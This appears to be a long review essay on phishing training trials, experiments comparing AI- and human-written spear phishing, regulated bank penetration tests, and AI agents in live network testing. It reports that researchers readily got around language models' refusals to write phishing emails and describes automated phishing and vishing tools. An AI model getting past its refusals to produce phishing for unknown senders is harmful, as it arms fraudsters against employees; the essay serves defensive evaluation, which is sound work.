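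About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of the email's arrival, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. For a phishing campaign that reaches 100 employees, Lain and colleagues expect between 8 and 25 reports, with a high probability that one arrives in the first five minutes. That probability seems a little optimistic for a campaign with only eight reports. If each report has a 10% chance of being that quick, the chance of at least one is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. Within half an hour, though, an early warning is very likely even with eight reports.

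The employees' reports were accurate enough to be useful. About 68% of them concerned malicious emails, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department only about one and a half a day to handle. In the last five months, employees sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and traced 252 real campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails.

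Positive feedback may help keep people reporting. Employees who were told that they had been right went on to report more than others did. But the group without feedback included people who had only ever reported harmless emails, which probably exaggerates the difference.

A report is most valuable if it comes before anyone has clicked. Rozema and Davis checked the order of events for each combination of template and training group, and found that the first report preceded the first click in 36% to 55% of cases. Training didn't make this more likely. In about half of cases, then, someone had clicked before the security team could have known. A quick report still limits the damage in those cases, because the team can block the fake website and reset the passwords of people who used it.

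The main argument for judging a programme by its report rate is that a report shows somebody recognized the message and did something useful about it. Employers can learn very little from a failure to click, since the employee may have been on holiday.

However, combining the click and report rates into one number can mislead. Pistachio emphasizes that users at the twelve-month stage reported suspicious emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked on them, up from 1.3 at three months, and calls this a shift towards vigilance. Pogorelec notes that reports fell by 19% after the six-month peak. The ratio kept improving because clicks fell faster, so a security team that relies on reports for early warning could miss the decline if it tracked only the ratio.

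Collective detection also depends on many people receiving the same message, because one recipient's report protects the others. If an attacker phones a single clerk, nobody else can report the call. Messages written separately for each employee could also be harder to detect this way, since the company in the 2022 trial found the remaining copies by looking for similar text.

### The case for keeping the training

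Few defenders of training now claim that the common version works well. *Traditional phishing training doesn't work*, a response from Phished, another training company, accepts the San Diego results and argues that employers need a broader programme than simulations with a lesson attached. It also concludes that such exercises have no impact, although the trial found a small one. Phished sells the broader kind of programme, but no trial described here has tested it, so the results neither support nor refute the claim that employers need one.

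A better argument is that the trials tested poor lessons. Hydari and colleagues compared the training pages in their 17 campaigns. The tendency to click again largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion, offered a simple rule of thumb, or explicitly asked people to report suspicious messages. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. If that is right, many employers are using the wrong design. But each page went with one particular lure and nobody assigned the pages at random, so the lures may explain some of the differences. The results justify a randomized trial to separate the effects of the pages from those of the lures.

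Defenders can also point out that simulations measure clicks, while employers care about break-ins. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organizations in South Korea in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Incidents are closer to what employers care about than anything measured in the trials, none of which counted real break-ins. But the finding is only a correlation, and organizations that take training seriously probably spend more on other kinds of security too.

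Others would keep the simulations but change their purpose. CREST's *Phishing your staff*, guidance from a British research centre on security threats, advises employers to ask why people clicked rather than who did. An employer might learn that its finance team is especially vulnerable to fake invoices. CREST opposes punishing people who fail, because employees who fear punishment are slow to report an attack or don't report it at all. The trials give little reason to reject this use of simulations, because it doesn't depend on whether the lesson works.

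### What to do with the results

Used that way, a simulation can help an employer find fixes that don't depend on employees' vigilance. Nearly a third of the hospital's staff clicked on the email about vacation policy, presumably because human resources departments often announce new policies by emailing a link. The employer could stop sending such links and post policies in one fixed place, so that any emailed link to a policy would be suspicious. If an hour passes before anyone reports the simulated email, the reporting button may be hard to find, or employees may never hear what happened to their earlier reports.

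Following an attack past the click is also worthwhile. Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical protection instead of training, particularly on physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. With these in place, many employees who fall for a fake login page would have nothing useful to give away. A simulation that stops at the click can't show whether an employer has this protection. It also doesn't test the email filter, because employers normally let simulated messages bypass it. The hospital did this, but it got the settings wrong for two groups, and the filter caught nearly all the messages sent to them.

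Simulations are good for comparing protections. In the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues, a random third of employees saw a short warning above the simulated emails, another third saw a detailed warning, and the rest saw none. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, those with the short one 1,427 times and those with the detailed one 1,289 times. The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, in the same company where training seemed to make matters worse. The true benefit may be smaller, because the company put these warnings only on its own tests, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

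Other employers could copy this design. An employer would need about 6,000 messages with the training and 6,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the San Diego training. Detecting an effect as large as that of the warnings would take about 240 of each. A company with 500 employees could therefore test a new warning in a single campaign, but would need two years of monthly campaigns to test its training for an effect as small as San Diego's.

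## Experiments comparing AI and human social engineers

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether it matters if a person or a language model writes a phishing message, which the workplace trials described so far were not designed to do. They sent some people a human-written message and others an AI-written one, then compared how many clicked. Several of these experiments found that the AI did as well as a skilled person. Sellers of automated phishing tests rely on that result, but they imply there is more evidence for it than there is.

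### The study behind the 54% figure

The most quoted result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. They expected targeted marketing emails, and did not know that these would imitate phishing or that anyone would track their clicks.

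The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam message, which the researchers had toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. The second group got an email written by human experts who followed published guidance on persuasion. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile, and then composed and sent an email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

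| Type of email | People who clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The head counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages. The gap between the AI emails and the spam is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tie between the AI and the experts is much less certain, because with groups this small the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take more than 750 people in each group.

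The experts and the AI also had different tasks. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, general enough to suit any student or researcher, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. The general email did as well as the tailored ones, but experts who had researched each recipient might have done better.

Only 60 of the 101 participants were counted as active because they clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others rarely check their email, which would make the true click rates higher. That is plausible, but it is impossible to tell how much higher, because clicking was one of the two signs of activity.

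In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with 112 participants, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44% and human-written ones up to 79%, as summarised in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, published on Schneier on Security, discussed that early work and predicted that language models would surpass people within a few years. The 2024 result looks like a step in that direction. However, the AI's best rate rose by only about 10 points between the two experiments, while the human rate fell by about 25, so most of the gap closed because the human email did worse. The emails and the participants also differed between the experiments.

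*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it is not a second confirmation.

### How the figure spread

Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard ones, and adds that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. All three numbers match those of Heiding and colleagues, so Microsoft's 54% almost certainly comes from the 14 clicks by 26 volunteers in their study, not from the large volume of email that Microsoft handles.

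Security vendors repeat the figure too. Adaptive Security's *AI Phishing vs. Traditional Phishing* contrasts 54% for AI-generated phishing with 12% for "traditional campaigns". It omits the human experts' result, also 54%, so a reader would conclude that AI makes phishing more than four times as effective. In the experiment, the AI matched the experts, and both did far better than spam.

According to the same sales page, an AI given five minutes in an IBM test produced phishing content "matching or exceeding" what experienced social engineers wrote in 16 hours. A news headline about the test, cited by Heiding and colleagues, made the weaker claim that the AI's emails were "nearly as convincing as a human".

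### What automation saves

The evidence on time and cost is firmer than the evidence on persuasion. When Heiding and colleagues did the tool's job by hand for four targets, they needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 minutes to write the email. Checking and correcting the AI's work took under 3 minutes per message. Running the tool with no human help cost about four cents per email.

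At those speeds, an employer would need about 560 hours of skilled work to write a personalized test email to each of 1,000 staff by hand, or 45 hours if people only checked the AI's drafts. Full automation would cost about $40. Few organizations would pay for 560 hours of work, which is one reason most phishing simulations use the same template for everyone.

The claim about profits depends on more assumptions. Heiding and colleagues value a successful fraud at $136 and assume that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one. They had no good data on that share, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers. Human experts make money in only one of their scenarios, where they earn about $6 an hour against $339 for the AI. Revenue per email is almost the same for both, so nearly all of the AI's advantage comes from the assumed time per email, which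 is 30 minutes for an expert and one minute for the AI.

Attackers also have to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would cost about $16,000 in engineering time. To break even, a criminal would have to target roughly 2,900 to 54,000 people, depending on how many clicks make money. An employer that buys a finished product can avoid this development cost.

Refusals by the AI models offered little protection. Most models refused explicit requests to write a phishing email, but the researchers easily got around this, and no model refused to research the targets. A legitimate email and a good phishing email can have identical text, so a model often can't tell them apart without information about the sender's purpose.

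### Tests on university and company staff

Volunteers recruited with a gift card are a poor substitute for employees at work. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test on 9,129 employees of an American public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organization, usually from an account an attacker has taken over. The university's security team sent the messages through its usual simulation system and let them bypass the email filter.

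GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails from the same instructions for three scenarios: a request from the recipient's supervisor, an announcement about an upcoming event, and a message from a colleague the recipient did not know. The AI's email did about as well as the professional's in the supervisor scenario and significantly better in the event scenario. Student workers were the most likely to click and to enter their details. Of the employees who entered their details, 34 answered a questionnaire, and their main reasons were who the sender seemed to be, how relevant the message was and how urgent it sounded.

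The university sent the emails to over 9,000 recipients, so it could measure precisely how well each one worked. But the experiment compared only a few emails and a single human writer, and the San Diego trial showed how much depends on the choice of lure. A different professional, or the same one on another day, might have reversed the result. The researchers also adjusted the human drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the writing, but it removed some of the choices that might have let a skilled deceiver beat the AI.

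Czybik and colleagues also review an experiment by Weinz and colleagues, who sent ordinary phishing emails, AI-written ones and ones with a QR code to staff at organizations of different sizes. Click rates passed 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails sometimes had higher click rates than the ordinary ones. The smallest company received 60 emails across all three formats, so a few employees could change its click rates substantially.

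Results from a single workplace may not apply elsewhere. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organizations, criticizes large phishing studies for drawing mostly on one or two organizations. Bethany and colleagues' study and the largest test of personalized AI phishing both have this limitation.

### When both sides write personal emails

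Czybik and colleagues ran their test with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which has 7,741 employees. They found public information online about 4,010 of them. Small language models running on the researchers' own computers turned this information into profiles and then into personalized emails, at a cost of about three cents each.

For 100 of those employees, chosen at random, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the emails instead. The researcher used the same kind of public information and the same fictitious senders as the AI, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Other employees got a generic email, written either by a person or by GPT-4o.

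| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personal, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the AI's personal emails because it divides by the number sent.) The human writer's success rate was more than twice the AI's. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 99 emails from the human writer, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 22 percentage points.

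This seems to conflict with the tie in the study of 101 volunteers, but two differences could explain it. The human in Braunschweig tailored every email, while the experts in the earlier study did not. The Braunschweig models were also much weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the earlier study's AI emails. The largest had 14 billion parameters, so an attacker could run it privately. In an informal trial with a few consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models.

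More advanced models could outperform a human expert who had only seven minutes per target, so there is no reason to treat the human rate as an upper bound on what they could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The experiment shows that small open models did worse than this expert, but not how the best models of 2026 would do.

The university required the researchers to tell staff that a phishing exercise was coming, though not exactly when. All the click rates might have been higher without this warning.

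### How much personal detail helps

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate. Their comparison exaggerates the benefit, because everyone who received a personalized email had some information online, while most people who received a generic email had none, and the two groups may be different kinds of employee. To check for this, the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online, and their results provide a fairer comparison.

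| Public information about the recipient | Personal AI email | Generic AI email | Generic human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Extensive | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the click rate averaged about 7% for the generic AI email and about 5% for the generic human one. Personalization multiplied these rates by about 1.5 to 2. This factor is rough because the generic rates are based on only about 100 people per cell, but "almost triples" is probably too high.

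Personalization barely helped with the employees who had the most information online. Czybik and colleagues compared the wording of the profiles and emails, and found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details when they had a lot of material. This weakness may disappear with better models. Another possible explanation is that people with large public profiles get many unsolicited academic invitations and have learned to ignore them.

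In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the amount of detail more directly. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States, who supplied their job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a description of a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote emails using increasing amounts of this information, from the workplace alone to all of it. Each participant rated how convincing up to eight emails were and chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

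Each added level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled over the three steps from least to most detail. The participants' explanations suggest that detail helps when it fits the recipient's situation. Mentioning the right project made an email believable, but vague or wrong details made people suspicious, as did requests that would normally arrive some other way.

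Participants knew that every email was a simulated phishing message, so the percentages can't predict behaviour in a real inbox. As the emails became more personal, the people who would not have clicked chose to report them less often and delete them more often. This finding still deserves a field test, because if employees do the same at work, an organization would receive fewer warnings about personal phishing even when it fools no more people.

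*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry archive. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones tended to seem less suspicious, which supports the view that personalization works. The comparison with real phishing emails does not show that AI beats a skilled human writer, because many real phishing emails are crude. The participants who saw the AI emails had also scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge, which may explain part of the difference.

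AI has done well with text messages too. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot in which 25 willing targets ranked personalized messages written by GPT-4 and by humans. They more often found GPT-4's messages convincing. However, the sample was small, and ranking messages for a researcher is very different from glancing at a phone between meetings.

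### A vendor's running comparison

Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that sells phishing simulations, has compared AI with its own human testers since 2023. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that AI has overtaken the human testers.

| Date of test | AI failure rate | Human failure rate | AI relative to human, per Hoxhunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
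| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

Hoxhunt adds the 31% and the 24% to report a "55% improvement" in AI relative to humans. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives both the relative figures and the underlying failure rates, which show that the AI fooled a slightly smaller share of people in 2025 than in 2023. It overtook the human testers because the share of people the testers fooled had almost halved.

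Hoxhunt warns against comparing the failure rates across the whole period, because its method changed. In 2023 a person and ChatGPT each wrote an email from the same single instruction. In later tests, Hoxhunt used an AI agent that had access to each recipient's role and country, and it kept refining the agent. The change also weakens the 55% figure, which compares a result from the old method with one from the new.

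The comparison between November 2024 and March 2025 is more informative. The agent sent 70,000 simulated emails in each test, and the failure rate among its recipients rose by about a third, while the rate for the human testers' emails hardly changed. Hoxhunt does not say how many people received the human testers' emails, but if it was at least about 3,200, which seems probable on a platform with millions of users, chance is unlikely to explain the AI's lead in March. Hoxhunt also does not explain how it decided who received which kind of email. If newer customers received more of the AI's messages, for example, that could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point.

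The agent was also used both to invent new attacks and to improve attacks that people had already written. Hoxhunt reports a single failure rate for both tasks, so some of the AI's success may be due to the work of the people it was being compared with. Hoxhunt sells the agent as part of its training product.

Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X* reports that the AI-generated share of phishing attacks reported in Hoxhunt's network jumped from 4% to 56% in December 2025, and that the trend continued into 2026. A few large campaigns might account for the sudden jump. The increase shows that attackers find AI convenient, but they would even if its emails were no better than their own.

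### AI as the reader

The same models can also check incoming email for signs of fraud. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97% of them, including all nine written by human experts. It did worst on everyday phishing from online databases, where it caught 81%. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. At that rate, an employee who receives 50 genuine emails a day would see seven or eight of them flagged.

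An ordinary commercial filter did much worse in Braunschweig. Czybik and colleagues tested the university's filter on 3,949 of their emails, and it flagged one. They had exempted their emails from the filter during the main experiment, but this result suggests the exemption made little difference.

A better filter could matter more than whether a person or an AI writes the lure. If the filter stopped 97% of the personal emails the AI wrote, and staff clicked on the rest at the Braunschweig rate, about one email in 320 would get a click, compared with one in ten without the filter. But an attacker could test lures against the same model before sending them, so the filter might not keep stopping 97%.

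### Telephone calls

Researchers have done less work on phone calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo and colleagues used publicly available AI components to build ViKing, a system that holds telephone conversations without human help. It called 240 recruited participants playing employees of a fictional company. About half disclosed information they should have protected, some of them despite explicit warnings about telephone fraud. The experiment had no human caller for comparison, and people may guard a fictional company's secrets less carefully than their employer's.

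In 2024, a human team narrowly beat an AI caller in a live contest at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. Bots competed again in 2025. Such a contest allows only a few calls, so a narrow win is weak evidence of whether humans or AI are better callers on average.

### From clicks to weaknesses

An AI that writes less effective emails than a human expert can still be the better choice for an attacker because it is cheaper. At the Braunschweig click rates, and assuming recipients decide independently, ten emails by the human expert have a 94% chance of getting at least one click. The AI needs about 25 emails to reach the same chance. Those 25 cost under a dollar, while the expert's ten take 70 minutes of skilled work.

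Volume is less useful to an organization that wants to find its weaknesses. Once a test has shown that some staff click on links, another hundred clicks mostly confirm it. A red team is useful when it finds weaknesses the client did not know about, such as a supplier that can change bank details by email or a help desk that accepts a date of birth as proof of identity. To find these, it has to decide which office to approach, notice when an odd reply reveals a gap in the procedure, and follow it up.

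In the email experiments, the AI did little of this work. Bethany and colleagues chose the scenarios, and Czybik and colleagues gave the models a list of fictitious senders to pick from. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built came closest to doing a tester's research, gathering accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. But the participants had already supplied their field and where they worked or studied, and the tool found facts about individuals rather than faults in an organization. Heiding and colleagues suggest that future research study what happens after a target clicks.

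In a fair test of AI as a red team, several organizations would let a human team and an AI examine the same procedures, with equal access and a fixed budget. Independent judges would count the separate weaknesses that each side found and the organization confirmed, along with false alarms and any harm to staff. If the AI matched the human team, that would justify handing it much more of the work than a tie in click rates does.

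The existing results support letting AI draft phishing simulations, with a person checking each one. In Braunschweig, the researchers read every email before it went out and removed four, roughly one in 800 of the personal AI emails, for inappropriate content that they attributed to the models making things up. At that rate, an employer that sent 50,000 such emails a year without checking them could expect about 60 of its staff to receive an inappropriate one.

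## Penetration tests on working organizations

The email experiments mostly ended when someone clicked a link or typed in a password. A threat-led penetration test continues from there. The testers imitate attackers the organization faces and try to reach something valuable on its live systems, such as the ability to release a payment. One test can cover people, procedures, suppliers and computers.

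### How a CBEST assessment runs

UK financial regulators have run such tests since 2014 under the CBEST scheme. According to the Bank of England's guide, an assessment takes nine to 12 months on average. It usually begins when the regulator writes to a bank, insurer or other financial firm, although a firm can also ask for one.

The firm first appoints a control group, a few senior people who manage the exercise and are the only employees who know about it. They refer to the firm by a code name, and the regulator must approve anyone who joins. The group and the regulator then agree on which services to test, choosing those whose failure could destabilize the financial system or cause customers intolerable harm. They also list the systems that support these services.

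Next, an outside intelligence company spends about ten weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. It writes one report on the weak points an outsider could find in the firm's people, processes and technology, including any leaked internal documents. A second report describes the attackers most likely to target the firm and sets out scenarios based on real attacks. The intelligence company must always consider malicious insiders and suppliers. Real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law, so the firm offsets some of their advantage by telling the intelligence company about its structure, suppliers and systems.

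A team of testers turns the scenarios into a plan and carries it out over roughly 14 weeks. They work on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to. If a scenario ends in destruction, they can go as far as the point where an attacker could do the damage. The control group can halt the test at any time.

When the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up" to the next stage of the attack. This makes sensible use of limited time, because a strong outer defence would otherwise leave everything behind it untested. But testers who reach the payment system have not necessarily shown that a real attacker could get there unaided. The guide requires them to record any such help in their report.

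CBEST has no pass mark. The firm writes a repair plan, and the regulator comments on it and then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. A firm may still want to look good, so testers have to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of leaving weak systems out of the test, tipping off its security team or pressing for a more positive report.

### What the 2025 review found

In its review of 13 assessments, the Bank of England (2025) counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as collecting employees' names or moving from one computer to another, so the figure is not a count of separate weaknesses. The Bank doesn't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

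Some of the weaknesses involved people and procedures. Staff were vulnerable to social engineering, and job descriptions and social media posts revealed information that helped the testers. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, a weakness that criminals have also exploited. The review does not report how many of the 13 assessments found each problem.

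A help desk that doesn't authenticate callers has a faulty procedure, but the review puts the help-desk finding under staff culture, awareness and training, and the NCSC's commentary on it recommends making everyone aware of attackers' tricks. Training achieved little in the field trials, so a firm would do better to introduce an identity check that a stranger can't pass, and then have someone phone in to test it.

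The most common scenarios were supplier compromise, social engineering and malicious insiders. These rankings reflect the threats more than the defences, because intelligence companies choose scenarios they consider plausible and severe, so the common ones did not necessarily succeed more often. Under CBEST's guide, these companies should also consider insiders and suppliers in every assessment, which may partly explain why those two scenarios are so common.

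American regulators rely more on tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through their response to an imagined attack, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* (2025). Such an exercise can show that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a system, but it is unlikely to reveal that the help desk gives passwords to strangers, because the managers probably believe that help desk staff follow the rules.

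### Weaknesses that keep coming back

The Bank of England's 2023 and 2024 reviews list many of the same problems. *American Banker* presents several quotations from the 2024 review as findings from 2025.

| Weakness | 2023 review | 2024 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored where an intruder can find them | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Sensitive details in job descriptions or on social media | Listed | Listed | Listed |
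| Accounts with more access than they need | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Poorly separated networks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Gaps in monitoring | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Staff open to phishing or other social engineering | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Help desks that barely check callers | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

The last two rows don't show that people and procedures got worse. The 2023 review praises prompt reporting of simulated phishing, but that example may come from a single firm. Help desks may have been just as lax in 2023, but fewer testers may have thought to call them.

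The repetition in the first five rows suggests that publishing the lessons has not been enough to get other firms to fix the same faults before their own tests. The reviews can't establish whether firms repair what the testers find, because each review covers only the firms in its own cycle. An insurer tested in 2023 may have completely fixed a weakness that testers then found at a bank in 2025.

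Even that conclusion needs some caution, because a weakness can become much rarer and still appear in every review. Suppose a bank has 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a password in an open folder. A thorough search has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the bank makes the habit ten times rarer, the chance is still 39%. Among 13 banks of that size, about five would still have the problem, and a review that lists common weaknesses without counting them would look the same as before.

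The regulators think that firms often repair too narrowly. In the 2025 review, they warn that quick fixes tend to leave the underlying weakness in place, and they ask firms to check that a repair works and reduces their exposure. Deleting one exposed password, for example, closes the finding but doesn't change the habit that put the password there. Repeating the scenario at the same firm a year later would show whether the underlying weakness had been fixed. The regulators could publish the share of repairs that pass such a retest without naming any firm, which would tell readers far more about repair than another list of common weaknesses.

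### Threat-led tests in EU law

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU in 2018 as a common EU framework for threat-led tests, so that a bank operating in several countries would not have to repeat the test for each national authority. It follows much the same order as CBEST, from intelligence and scenarios to a secret test on live systems and a repair plan.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select. These firms must normally run one at least every three years, though authorities can ask for more or fewer. When a supplier runs technology that supports a function under test, the firm must make sure that the supplier takes part. This can help the firm investigate weaknesses at its suppliers, which it often can't do alone.

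Many of a firm's staff may be replaced in the three years between full tests, so the firm needs smaller tests during that time. Cheap automation would be most useful for these smaller tests.

### Five months inside a federal agency

The published CBEST reviews combine the results of many firms, so they can't show how one weakness leads to the next. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published a detailed account of a single test that its red team carried out on a large federal organization in 2023. The team spent about five months simulating an unannounced attack by a foreign state's hackers, and another three months helping the defenders improve.

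The team got in twice, once through an unpatched server and once through phishing. It phished several employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them fell for it. People in such jobs have to open messages from strangers, so training probably could not have protected them all. From that employee's computer, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. Two of the accounts it gained had passwords that nobody had changed in over eight years. The team eventually took control of the organization's main network and used its trusted connections to get into a partner organization.

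The organization would have learned very little about this risk from a click rate. One employee's mistake gave the team a way in, but old passwords and loosely restricted connections between networks let it go much further. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely test routes from one organization to another, partly because of legal agreements and divided ownership of the networks.

The defenders never realized that an intruder was in the network, although some had seen signs of one. Security software caught several of the testers' tools, including the first phishing payload, but defenders did not always read its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators investigated strange network activity for weeks without the security team knowing. Defenders didn't monitor one type of traffic because they believed their parent organization was monitoring it.

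Staff also discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the red team controlled. The Bank of England's 2024 review reports a related problem, in which an intruder could watch firms coordinate their response. An organization can fix this very cheaply by agreeing in advance on a separate way to communicate.

Even a software flaw with an available patch took time to fix. The red team promptly told its contacts about the unpatched server, but the organization took over two weeks to apply the patch. Code for exploiting the flaw became public about two weeks after the team got in, so other attackers probably had it before the server was patched. The organization later removed over 30% of its service accounts, which are used by software rather than people, and rebuilt whole groups of servers.

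CISA's team stayed to help with the repairs and met the defenders every week. It withheld the details of its attack so that they would learn to detect suspicious behaviour instead of looking for particular files. Response times improved, and the defenders began to uncover activity they had missed. This is better evidence of repair than a finished plan, although the people judging the improvement had also helped produce it.

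CISA (2023) describes another undetected test, at a large critical infrastructure organization with mature security. The red team moved between several sites, and the organization failed to notice even when the team tried to trigger a response. However, extra login prompts kept the team out of one sensitive system. CISA publishes these accounts to teach lessons, so they may describe worse failures than its tests usually find.

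### AI agents against professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 computers and other devices. Each professional received $2,000 and worked actively for up to ten hours.

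The researchers built ARTEMIS, a system in which a supervising AI model divides the work among other AI agents and a separate component checks their findings. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mixture of models, and counted only the first ten hours of each run. Severe or technically difficult findings scored higher.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
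|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third on a simple count of valid weaknesses, because two professionals found 13 each. With one run of each version and ten people, chance could easily have moved it up or down a few places. But the result shows that an AI agent could find serious weaknesses on a live network about as well as a capable professional.

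Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with about $60 for a professional, but the cost advantage is less clear than that. The $18 version, which ran on GPT-5, beat only half of the professionals and was wrong in nearly half of its submissions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the person who watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, or the university IT employee who monitored the network.

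ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old machine that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its page. But it struggled with graphical screens and so missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. It also sometimes reported that a login had succeeded when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

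The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had the skill to exploit them but had trouble recognizing where to look. The same problem could matter in tests of people, where an odd reply from a clerk may be the only sign that a procedure has a gap.

The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at breaking into networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was about $168, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models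 a head start.

### The people left out of the AI tests

Neither of these tests included people as targets. The simulated network had no real users. The university study classed phishing and other social engineering as unsafe activity, and the researchers could shut down an agent for it. The study also put outside vendors and cloud providers off limits. Lin and colleagues themselves list phishing among the ways that most real breaches happen.

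One weakness they found was a university mail server that let anyone send properly signed email without logging in, which would have made a fraudulent message look genuine. In a full threat-led test, the testers might have sent such a message to see whether staff acted on it and how quickly somebody reported it, but here the weakness could only count as a server fault.

ARTEMIS also faced little active defense, because the university's IT team knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show whether ARTEMIS would have stayed hidden for five months, as CISA's team did, or been caught quickly.

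The exclusions were reasonable, because a supervisor can cut off an agent's network connection at once but can't undo a phone call in which the agent frightened a clerk. Because of them, though, these results don't show how well AI can test a help desk or a supplier's staff. The best evidence on that is still the experiments with emails and phone calls, which didn't continue the attack inside a working organization.

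### Dividing the work between people and AI

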